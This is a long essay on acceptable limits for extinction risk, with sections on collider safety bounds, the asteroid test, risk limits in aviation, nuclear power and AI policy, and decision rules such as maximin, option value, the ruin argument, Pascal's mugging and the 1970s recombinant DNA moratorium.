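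Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient above 1, which they think most evidence on individuals supports, but they warn that nobody knows whether it also describes humanity's attitude to its own extinction. People may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than a risk to the species, because other people will live on. They also worry that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

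The 3 percent discount rate also matters because it gives welfare a century from now only about a twentieth of the weight of the same welfare today, so the model is very far from weighting 10<sup>17</sup> future lives equally. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and no finite period of abundance could compensate for losing it.

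### The asteroid test

Another approach compares artificial risks with natural ones. An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. Such an impact might well cause human extinction, so Kent put the risk of extinction from asteroids at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Under the *asteroid test*, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 1 in a billion per year. A more cautious version requires it to be very much smaller.

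People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for the collider bounds. It would not have given them a clear result, because the bound from exploding stars is 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran, which narrowly fails a threshold of 1 in a billion but passes one of 1 in 100 million.

The test has some appeal because people live with the risk from asteroids and seldom think about it. If they would hardly notice that risk doubling, a similar risk from an experiment may seem too small to worry about. Kent found that many thoughtful people accepted some version of this argument, but he rejected it. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, so its killings hardly affect the total number of deaths. He added that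 the risk from asteroids may be avoidable, because people can look for them and may be able to deflect them.

The test also has no obvious way to account for the combined risk of several projects. A thousand activities that each just passed it would together create a risk of about 1 in a million per year, a thousand times the natural background risk used to justify them. A society could avoid this by setting one limit on total risk and dividing it among its projects, but somebody would then have to decide which projects deserved a share.

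### Limits in use, and proposals for AI

Some industries have used numerical risk limits for decades, though none of these limits concerns extinction. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

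Planners of missions to bring back samples from Mars have used a limit of 1 in a million per mission on the chance that an unsterilised Martian particle escapes into the Earth's environment. Most escapes would probably do no harm. If only one escape in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, the limit would keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 in a billion per mission.

If Buck reported it correctly, Compton's limit of three in a million applied to the atomic bomb project as a whole and reflected his fear of a Nazi victory. By her account, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this would rule out any risk at all, but he evidently thought a small enough risk was worth taking to win the war.

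AI companies have mostly avoided numbers like these. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 4 percent for how well it set a risk tolerance. The developer had promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but had not defined the term.

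Koessler and colleagues think companies should decide how much risk they would accept and use that to help choose capability thresholds. They do not think numerical limits should settle decisions by themselves yet, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a company that had to stay below a limit would have an incentive to produce a low estimate. This approach is sensible for now, but it means a company can meet its own thresholds without anyone knowing how much risk remains.

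The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed an explicit limit. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony that he gave on 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Russell said that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept something close to 1 in 100 million per year. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he argued instead from nuclear power. If 1 in 10 million per year is acceptable for a meltdown, he said, the figure for extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. (Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives his figure for a meltdown as 1 in a million.)

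The argument from meltdowns supports a much stricter limit than Russell drew from it. He set the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than the one for a meltdown, but even if a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 820,000 times as many. His limit is easier to defend as a version of the asteroid test, though it then shares that test's weaknesses. Even a limit of 1 in 100 million per year would allow 82 expected deaths annually.

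Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Some company heads have put the total chance of catastrophe, not the yearly chance, at 10 percent or more. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, which fits Russell's multiple. If the whole risk falls in the year when somebody switches on a particular system, the multiple is a hundred times larger.

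At the other extreme, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 percent if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions in return. AI Impacts calculates that a 2 percent risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's figure was for a single gamble with an extraordinary prize, so it gives little support to a company that wants to release a slightly better product.

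Members of the public seem more cautious. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent of whom wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to reduce the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

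These answers show that many people would give up a great deal for safety, but not how small a risk they would accept. Someone who prefers a 0.5 percent risk to a 5 percent risk may find both intolerable, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. The comparison with aviation is also hard to interpret. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, which is reassuring because a crash kills only the people on one aircraft. If everyone in the world boarded the same aircraft, that risk would mean about 270 expected deaths.

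### Where 1 in 10,000 stands

The table below compares these limits with the risk from a project that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction and is over within a year. Several of the limits are for other kinds of harm, so the comparison assumes people would apply the same number to extinction.

| Limit | What it measures | 1 in 10,000 is | What could make 1 in 10,000 acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
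| Kent, with future lives: 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | Extinction, per year | 10<sup>18</sup> times too high | The project reduces other extinction risks by more than it adds |
| Kent, present lives only: 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | Extinction, per year | 100 billion times too high | A benefit that would justify 820,000 deaths |
| Asteroid test: 1 in a billion | Extinction, per year | 100,000 times too high | A natural risk 100,000 times higher |
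| Russell: 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Extinction, per year | 10,000 to 100,000 times too high | Letting benefits outweigh the background comparison |
| Mars samples: 1 in a million | Escape of a particle, per mission | 100 times too high | Nothing, as a disaster cannot be likelier than the escape that causes it |
| Compton: 3 in a million | Extinction, per project | About 33 times too high | An alternative even worse than a Nazi victory |
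| American aviation: 1 in a billion | Catastrophic failure, per flight-hour | About 11 times too high | Spreading the same total risk over more than 11 years |
| British nuclear plants: 1 in 10,000, ideally below 1 in a million | One person's death, per plant per year | At the upper limit | Ignoring how many people would die together |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 2: 1 in 87,000 | Extinction, once | About 9 times too high | A slightly lower aversion to risk |
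| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5: 1 in 360 | Extinction, once | About 28 times below the limit | Growth of 30 percent per year and a 3 percent discount rate |
| Australian survey: half refuse 1 percent | Catastrophe, once | 100 times below the risk they refused | Unknown, since the question concerned a larger risk |
| Aaronson: 2 percent | Extinction, once | 200 times below the limit | Answers to humanity's greatest questions |

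A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is clearly acceptable only if the benefit is enormous and decision-makers give the distant future little weight. It is within the upper limit for British nuclear plants only because that limit treats each person's death separately. For an ordinary physics experiment, whose main benefit is knowledge, even the loosest limit that ignores benefits would be a poor justification for 820,000 expected deaths.

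If 1 in 10,000 is instead the chance that a safety argument is unsound, and one in 1,000 such failures would lead to disaster, the resulting risk is 1 in 10 million. That would satisfy Compton, but it is a hundred times too high for the asteroid test and 100 million times too high for Kent.

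## Decision rules for irreversible losses

Kent's limits depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill, but not directly on whether anyone could undo it. If permanence matters in its own right, lowering the limits may not be enough, and irreversible losses may need a different kind of rule.

*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) describes two useful meanings of the term. An irreversible action may close off choices that people will later want, or it may destroy something irreplaceable. Extinction does both. Kent's figure of 10<sup>17</sup> future lives already includes the irreplaceable loss, so adding a further penalty for permanence may count it twice. The loss of future choices is separate, and can be a reason to wait even when the expected benefits of going ahead exceed the expected costs.

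### When it pays to wait

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying cases such as the development of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or later but never restore. If people expect to learn what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, called *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both results hold even if people do not dislike risk. According to the OECD, the extra value exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

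Suppose that an experiment has a probability *p* of causing extinction, which would kill *L* people. Physicists can run it now or study it for a year first. If the danger is real, the study will reveal it with probability *q*, and the physicists will cancel the experiment. If there is no danger, the study will not raise a false alarm. Running the experiment now costs *pL* lives on average, and running it after the study costs *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. If *D* is the harm done by the delay, measured in lives, waiting pays roughly when

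*p* × *q* × *L* > *D*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, *q* is one half and 8.2 billion people are alive, the left side is 410,000. The physicists should therefore wait unless a year's delay would be as bad as 410,000 deaths. Even at a million dollars per life, much less than American regulators use, the study would be worth $410 billion, far more than any collider has cost.

The table gives the value of the study in lives for different values of *p* and *q*. The right-hand column is for a 99.99 percent chance that the safety argument is sound, with 1 in 1,000 failures leading to disaster.

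| Chance that the study reveals a real danger | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 410,000 | 410 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,200 | about 8 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Cost-benefit analysis usually recommends a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how the chance to learn changes this rule. Suppose, very generously, that the experiment's discoveries would be worth a million lives and that a year's delay would reduce that by 50,000. With 820,000 expected deaths, running the experiment now has a net value of 180,000, so the usual rule recommends it. But waiting for the study has a net value of about 540,000, because it avoids half of the expected deaths. Traeger would divide this into 410,000 for what the physicists might learn and 130,000 for being able to run the experiment later even if they learned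 nothing. The physicists should run the experiment now only if the net value of doing so exceeds the sum of these two parts.

If no study could reveal the danger, the first part disappears. Waiting is then worth 130,000, which is less than the 180,000 from running the experiment now. If the risk were twice as high, the expected deaths would exceed the benefits and the physicists should cancel. Waiting for information that will never come doesn't help in either case. A ten-year delay would postpone any disaster by ten years, which at a risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth 8.2 million years of life on average, but it would also postpone the benefits. A study also has no value if the laboratory would go ahead whatever it found.

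The case for delay therefore depends heavily on *q*. Before Castle Bravo, *q* was high for anyone who thought of bombarding lithium-7 with neutrons. *q* is much lower for a danger that appears only at full scale.

The losses from delay matter too. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* argues that expected value alone favours developing something like molecular nanotechnology slowly. If the technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a small part of the benefit, whereas a mistake might do harm indefinitely. But delay can also close off choices, for instance if a research team breaks up and nobody can reassemble it.

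### Acting on the worst case

Until 2023, guidance for American regulators let them consider postponing a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) points out that regulators often need the missing data to calculate whether the delay is worthwhile. The formula for waiting has the same problem, because it requires at least a rough idea of *p* and *q*.

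Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it does not use probabilities. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That seems excessively cautious unless the difference between 5 and 6 is important, as it would be if people needed 6 to survive.

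Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, defended maximin only for a special kind of case. He took three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and added the last one below:

- *No reliable probabilities.* People do not know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- *Little interest in further gains.* Maximin guarantees them an acceptable minimum, and they care relatively little about getting more.
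- *An unacceptable worst case.* The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- *A realistic threat.* The worst case is credible.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two offers. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might reasonably take the first offer, but it would be foolhardy to risk the bullet for an extra $50 with no idea of the chance.

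A collider easily meets some of these conditions. Extinction is unacceptable, and most people could live contentedly without knowing what the machine would discover. Whether we have reliable probabilities depends on how far we trust the physicists' bounds. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. Anyone who trusts the bound of 2 in 100 million for RHIC faces bounded uncertainty and has less need of maximin. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since the physicists denied that strangelets were a realistic threat.

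A transformative technology might end most poverty and disease but might also escape human control. Probabilities are less reliable for such a technology than for a collider, and many experts may find the threat realistic. The difficulty is that people care about the gains. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases associated with artificial intelligence would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. People who gave up the technology might also lack an acceptable minimum if they remained exposed to other dangers that it could have averted.

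Sunstein therefore thinks Gardiner's argument risks being trivial. Of course people should remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so, but real disputes usually arise because the precaution requires a large sacrifice. The collider is a partial exception. Many people outside physics would lose little if it never ran, while the physicists would lose their life's work, so whether the condition about gains holds depends on whom we ask.

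The condition about realism is also hard to reconcile with the one about probabilities, because people need some idea of how likely a threat is to dismiss it as unrealistic. Hopster notes that other philosophers impose similar requirements under names such as "anti-paranoia" and "de minimis". These are compatible with Gardiner's first condition if people can tell that a threat is not negligible without being able to assign it a probability. It is doubtful that they can do so for strangelets, because the dispute is about whether the threat is negligible. Judgements about which threats are realistic also become outdated quickly. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops a good case for maximin, and Sunstein says the example now looks badly out of date.

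Some economists argue that people always have probabilities, because their choices reveal what odds they would accept. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer odds from the choices of his two Labradors, but this does not mean the dogs have good evidence about what a strange noise is. Another suggestion is to treat unknown outcomes as equally likely. This rule is no help, because the probabilities depend so much on how people list the outcomes. For a collider with two possible outcomes, it would give a 50 percent chance of destroying the world, and adding a third outcome to the list would lower that to 33 percent.

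*Minimax regret* gives more weight to lost benefits. For each option, people calculate their regret, which is how much better off they could have been under each possible state of the world, and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Physicists who cancel a safe collider lose its discoveries, but running a dangerous one would destroy humanity, so the rule still favours cancelling. It could favour going ahead with a technology that might also save humanity from something else, because the two regrets would then be similar in size.

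### Rules between maximin and expected value

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defended precautions against worst cases without asking people to ignore everything else. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, that politicians delay when a precaution costs money immediately and its benefits are far in the future, and that people cannot always assign probabilities to outcomes. The first two reasons concern mistakes in applying expected value, and only the third is a reason to go beyond it.

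Sunstein's version is easier to apply to a transformative technology than Gardiner's because it does not assume that people are indifferent to the gains. In his 2024 article, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against it. People may be able to give rough answers to both questions even when they cannot give rough probabilities. Extinction is so much worse than other outcomes that the decision will usually depend on how much people would lose by taking the precaution. A precaution against extinction passes easily if they would lose little, but the test becomes indecisive when the precaution is to give up something enormously valuable.

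Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a more exact compromise. She argues that reasonable people may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities, as long as better outcomes still count. If a good outcome has probability *P*, a cautious person might weight it by *P*<sup>2</sup> and give the remaining weight to the bad outcome. In her example, a musical career has a 10 percent chance of a success worth 10, and a legal career has a 99 percent chance of a success worth 1. Their expected values are almost equal, at 1 and 0.99. Squaring the probabilities lowers the value of the legal career only to 0.98, but lowers that of the musical career to 0.1.

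Buchak also argues that when people choose for others whose attitudes to risk they do not know, they should be as cautious as any reasonable person could be. This rule seems right for an experiment that endangers everyone. She adds that attitudes to risk matter most for gambles that people take only once, since the results of repeated gambles average out.

For a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, however, squaring the chance of survival makes little difference. The chance of survival is 0.9999, and its square is about 0.9998, so the weight on extinction only doubles to 1 in 5,000. Raising the chance of survival to the hundredth power would make the weight about a hundred times larger, but someone who did that consistently would value a 99 percent chance of a prize at only 37 percent of the prize. Ordinary caution can therefore justify a somewhat stricter limit on extinction risk, but nothing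 close to maximin.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that this dislike of risk is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Others doubt that precaution has a single basis. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that several practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than his single rule.

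### Why repeated risks end in ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that people should not take even small risks of extinction, because taking them repeatedly is eventually fatal. They compare humanity to a gambler who keeps betting until he loses everything. If each venture carries a fixed risk *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* independent ventures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", but they would apply this rule only to irreversible harm that can spread through the whole system. For local harm, they would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. On this basis they favour severe limits on genetically modified organisms but regard the harm from nuclear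 energy as comparatively limited.

The argument is a valid objection to a society that judges each gamble separately and accepts every one that seems small enough. If a 1 in 10,000 risk is acceptable once, it is hard to explain why the same risk would be unacceptable the next time. But the conclusion requires the gambles to continue indefinitely at the same risk. A society could take ten such risks and stop, with a 99.9 percent chance of survival.

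The risk can also fall as people learn. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 for the first venture and halves with each later one. The risks of an endless series then add up to only 2 in 10,000, so humanity has about a 99.98 percent chance of surviving all of them. Some slower declines also keep the total finite, but others only postpone ruin. If the risk of the *n*th venture is 1 in 10,000*n*, for example, the total grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain, although it becomes more likely than not only after on the order of 2<sup>10,000</sup> ventures. However, nobody can assume the risk will fall, since a new venture may be more dangerous than the last.

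Abstaining may also lead to ruin. If asteroids alone cause extinction once every 100 million years on average, a society that never takes any risk of its own will still die out eventually. A single venture with a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would shorten the society's expected future by 10,000 years. But if success reduced the yearly risk from asteroids by 1 percent, it would lengthen that future by about a million years. We therefore cannot use the ruin argument to show that abstaining is safer without comparing the risks of both choices.

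Taleb and colleagues' second argument is that harm that lasts forever is infinite while gains are always finite, so any probability of such harm, however small, outweighs every possible gain. But by the same reasoning, a permanent improvement in human life would be infinite, and so would the loss if humanity died out because it had refused a technology that could have saved it. With infinite losses on both sides, the calculation favours neither accepting nor refusing a technology. Humanity's future also seems likely to be finite, in which case extinction is an immense loss but not an infinite one.

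They exempt nature, treating natural variations as having practically no chance of causing ruin because the Earth has survived trillions of them every day for 3 billion years. They add, "otherwise we would not be here". But we could only be here to observe a record of survival, and this survivorship effect makes the record weaker evidence than it looks.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Read argues that people should be more cautious when they cannot calculate a risk, because the less they know, the more room there is for a devastating outcome. If climate models are unreliable, for instance, the climate may turn out better or much worse than they predict.

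The economist Martin Weitzman gave this idea a mathematical form in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument concerns *fat-tailed* distributions, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely than on a bell curve. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing weight, where nobody exceeds ten average adults, with wealth, where one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined.

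Weitzman asked how much people should give up today to have a little more income in a future that might be disastrous. Suppose their coefficient of risk aversion is 2, so an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time income halves. The average value of an extra dollar is the sum, over every possible number of halvings, of its value times the probability of that outcome. If each outcome is more than a quarter as likely as the one with one fewer halving, the terms keep growing and the total is infinite.

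On a bell curve with a known width, extreme outcomes become rare quickly enough to keep the expected loss finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited data, and Weitzman showed that allowing for this uncertainty makes the tail fat enough for the expected loss to be infinite. Taken literally, this result, which he called the *dismal theorem*, implies that people should sacrifice almost everything they have to protect the future.

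William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. People who accepted the second condition would pay any price to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of destitution, and nobody behaves like that. Weitzman had recognised that setting a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be would avoid the infinity. The answer then depends on the limit chosen, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

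The theorem has less force for a single experiment that might cause extinction, because the number of lives at stake is finite. But a small chance that the risk is much higher than reported can still account for nearly all of the total risk, as in Ord and colleagues' calculations about faulty safety arguments. This supports Read only to the extent that physicists have some reason to think the risk might be that high.

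### Why society may not avert every catastrophe

Even if each precaution is worth its cost, taking all of them may not be. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved this in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), using a model in which catastrophes permanently reduce what people can consume.

Suppose society faces five similar catastrophes. People would give up 20 percent of their income to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 15 percent, so each precaution looks worthwhile by itself. But averting one makes the future more secure, so people will then give up less to avert another. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, Martin and Pindyck's equations imply that people would give up about 16.7 percent of their remaining income to avert a second catastrophe and 14.3 percent to avert a third. Since each costs 15 percent, society should avert two and accept the risk of the other three. Averting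 all five would use up 56 percent of income and leave people very slightly worse off than averting none.

The effect matters only if the precautions are expensive. Cancelling one collider would cost a tiny fraction of the world's income and would hardly affect what people could spend on preventing asteroid impacts or pandemics. Banning a whole field of technology might be expensive enough to compete with other precautions for money, and people should then decide about all of them together. Maximin and the ruin argument do not help with that decision, because they do not rank catastrophes by cost.

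### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected value allows such comparisons, but a large enough promised payoff can outweigh a tiny probability of receiving it. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet, claims to have magical powers, and promises him a vast number of extra days of happy life in return. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance that this is true, a promise of far more than 10<sup>15</sup> days makes the expected value favour handing over the wallet.

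A similar problem arises when people multiply small probabilities by the number of possible future lives. At the upper end of the range that AI Impacts cites, 10<sup>54</sup> people might live in the future. A 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of saving them would then be worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives on average, over 10,000 times the number of people alive now. Someone who followed expected value strictly would have to let everyone alive today die for that chance, as long as humanity still continued. Nobody could show that the chance was 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> rather than a billion times smaller.

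The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts that a tiny chance of something good enough can outweigh a certain benefit, arguing in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse. Suppose somebody can either save one life for certain or have a 99 percent chance of saving a thousand. The second option seems better. It seems better still to reduce that chance by 1 percent of its value and multiply the number of lives saved by another thousand. After about 2,060 steps like these, the chance is only 1 in a billion. Anyone who still prefers to save the one life for certain must either reject one of the steps or give up the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Rejecting a step means holding that, at some point, no increase in the number of lives can make up for a slight fall in probability.

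This is a strong argument against ignoring every probability below a sharp threshold. But Pascal still doesn't have to believe the mugger. A larger promise is also harder to believe, and if its probability falls faster than the promise grows, the expected value falls. Wilkinson's argument applies when the probabilities are given, but Pascal has to work out what probability to assign.

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, which would make confidence above 99.99 percent a practical certainty. He reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the next day and does not worry about it.

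Buffon's argument does not carry over to extinction. The man in his example perhaps ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that day because he can do little about it, but the same daily risk would give him a 3.6 percent chance of dying within a year. If everyone faced that risk today, about 820,000 people would die. A cut-off for single actions would also let people divide a large risk into many small ones. Ten thousand separate ventures, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, would all fall below Buffon's cut-off, but together they would have almost a 10 percent chance of ending humanity.

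A probability of 1 in 10,000 is far larger than the mugger's. It is slightly less than the chance of tossing thirteen heads in a row, and British nuclear regulators take precautions against risks a hundred times lower. At 1 in 10,000, the 820,000 expected deaths among people now alive would be reason enough for precaution, without any speculation about the distant future. The mugging problem becomes serious at much lower probabilities, for example near Kent's limit of 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. People discussing an experiment at that level cannot tell a risk of 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> from one of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, although the expected loss is 100 million times greater for the first.

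## The objection that precaution blocks valuable research

Cancelling an experiment means losing whatever it would have achieved, and postponing it means losing some of that. Critics of precaution say these losses include benefits such as cures or cheap energy, as well as knowledge that would have protected people from other dangers. They also complain that precaution rewards speculation over evidence, because anyone who can imagine a disaster can delay a project that has a lot of data behind it.

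Researchers can sometimes measure lost benefits, as they did after Japan shut down its nuclear reactors. Lost knowledge is harder to value because nobody knows what an experiment that never took place would have found. The complaint about speculation concerns how people argue, so it could be fair even if precaution led to no loss of benefits or knowledge.

The philosopher Max More's *proactionary principle* addresses all three. More considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, even critical, to humanity, and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, and count the opportunities lost to a restriction. More also wants restrictions to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. This favours freedom for most technologies, but extinction is so large a harm that proportionality can support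 a strict limit. Someone applying More's principle to a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction would have to weigh the lost opportunities against 820,000 expected deaths, just as Kent would.

### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a general theory of why taking risks makes people safer in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He had already defended the central idea in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In it, he objected to the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will not go wrong. He argued that people learn by discovering where their ideas fail, so forbidding errors also prevents learning. The first models of a machine are seldom reliable, and later models become safer as people find the faults. He thought the steam engine would never have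 survived such a rule.

Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, preventing harms before they happen, with *resilience*, the ability to recover from unexpected harms. A society that tries to prevent every conceivable harm will have fewer resources left to cope with the ones it failed to foresee, and people can always conceive of more. He wanted people to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms and rely on resilience for the rest.

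Walter Olson's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in *Reason*, describes ways precautions can backfire. If needless safety measures make air tickets more expensive, for example, more people drive, which is more dangerous. Precautions also make people poorer, and poorer people live less safely. Olson quotes an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. He infers that a rule costing $50 million per life saved probably causes more deaths than it prevents.

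Even if Olson is right, precautions against extinction can be very expensive and still pass this test. Removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction saves 820,000 lives on average, so at $50 million per life the precaution could cost up to $41 trillion. If 99.99 percent describes confidence in the safety argument and the risk is only 1 in 10 million, the limit is $41 billion, about four times the $10 billion that Reason gives as the cost of the Large Hadron Collider. Wildavsky's point about wealth is therefore a weak reason to run a particular experiment, but it could be a strong reason not to ban a whole industry.

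Wildavsky's main argument, about learning, fails if the first error kills everyone, as igniting the atmosphere would have done. He seems to have accepted this limit. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), an essay on government planning, describes a hypothetical situation in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then "need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". In his later book, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better.

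The 1979 letter also describes the collider debate well: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Wildavsky meant this as a warning, since people can theorize far more disasters than they have ever experienced. Anyone who exempts unsurvivable errors from trial and error still has to set a knowledge condition for them, and Wildavsky did not solve that problem.

People can still use trial and error on parts of a dangerous project. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, could have tested a small amount of lithium-7 first. A ban that also covered such small experiments would remove the best way to find out whether the large experiment was safe.

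### Benefits that nobody can name

Wildavsky's idea that today's risks prepare us for tomorrow's dangers also appears in the dispute about the LHC. *Why the world won't end, part 8*, a blog post from America's Future, suggests that without the collider we might miss "some crucial bit of physics" that was the only way to avoid a future calamity. The post concedes that this is unlikely but notes that the probability is not zero.

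The post comments on an article in Reason by its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey. Bailey based his own defence of the LHC mainly on cosmic rays, but he also reported that Mangano told his audience in Oxford that "Jeopardizing the future of scientific research would be a global catastrophe." That may be true of research as a whole, but the proposal was to stop one machine.

The argument that collider research might help us avert a future calamity relies on a benefit that nobody has specified. Defenders of the colliders usually refused to count unspecified harms, with good reason, since people can invent a harm for anything. They can't then count an unspecified benefit just because its probability is not zero. We have no idea which is larger if we count both. Ignoring both means we have to compare the dangers that physicists have described, such as strangelets, with the discoveries they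 expect, such as the Higgs boson.

A defender might reply that research has a track record of unforeseen benefits, including the medical uses of Curie's radium. It is reasonable to expect that some future experiments will also prove useful in ways nobody predicted. We have no similar record of unforeseen extinctions, but nobody would have survived human extinction to record it. The history of benefits is a fair reason to give research some credit for ordinary ones, but a much weaker reason to think that one collider will reveal the only means of saving humanity.

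Even someone who accepts the argument should apply it mainly to permanent bans. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that the collider would reveal physics that humanity will need to survive, and that the need is equally likely to arise in any of the next thousand years. Cancelling the collider permanently gives up that entire chance. Delaying it by a year matters only if the need arises in the year when the knowledge would have been ready but isn't, which has a probability of about 1 in a billion.

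### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli*. According to AI Impacts, other biologists persuaded him not to, because they feared that the bacteria might escape the laboratory and harm the world.

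Berg then chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1974 the committee asked biologists to suspend certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some disagreed, but all complied. The following year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. They concluded that most of the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, but that experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes should remain forbidden. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Over the following decades the experiments proved mostly safe, and the authorities gradually relaxed many of the rules.

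Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had "overestimated the risks", but that they had no data to go on and "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". In 2015 he recalled that the committee had privately thought there was probably little or no risk, "but … nobody could say zero risk". Critics can fairly cite this as a case in which precaution slowed research because of a danger that turned out to be small. But Berg was distinguishing between a wrong estimate and a bad decision. (As chairman of the committee, he had an interest in the distinction.)

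The safe record alone does not show that the rules were unnecessary, because the experiments that biologists considered most dangerous remained forbidden and the guidelines may have prevented accidents in others. The gradual relaxation of the rules is better evidence, since each time the authorities relaxed a rule and no harm followed, they had some reason to think it had been stricter than necessary. In effect, biologists began with anticipation and moved towards Wildavsky's trial and error once they thought they could survive the errors.

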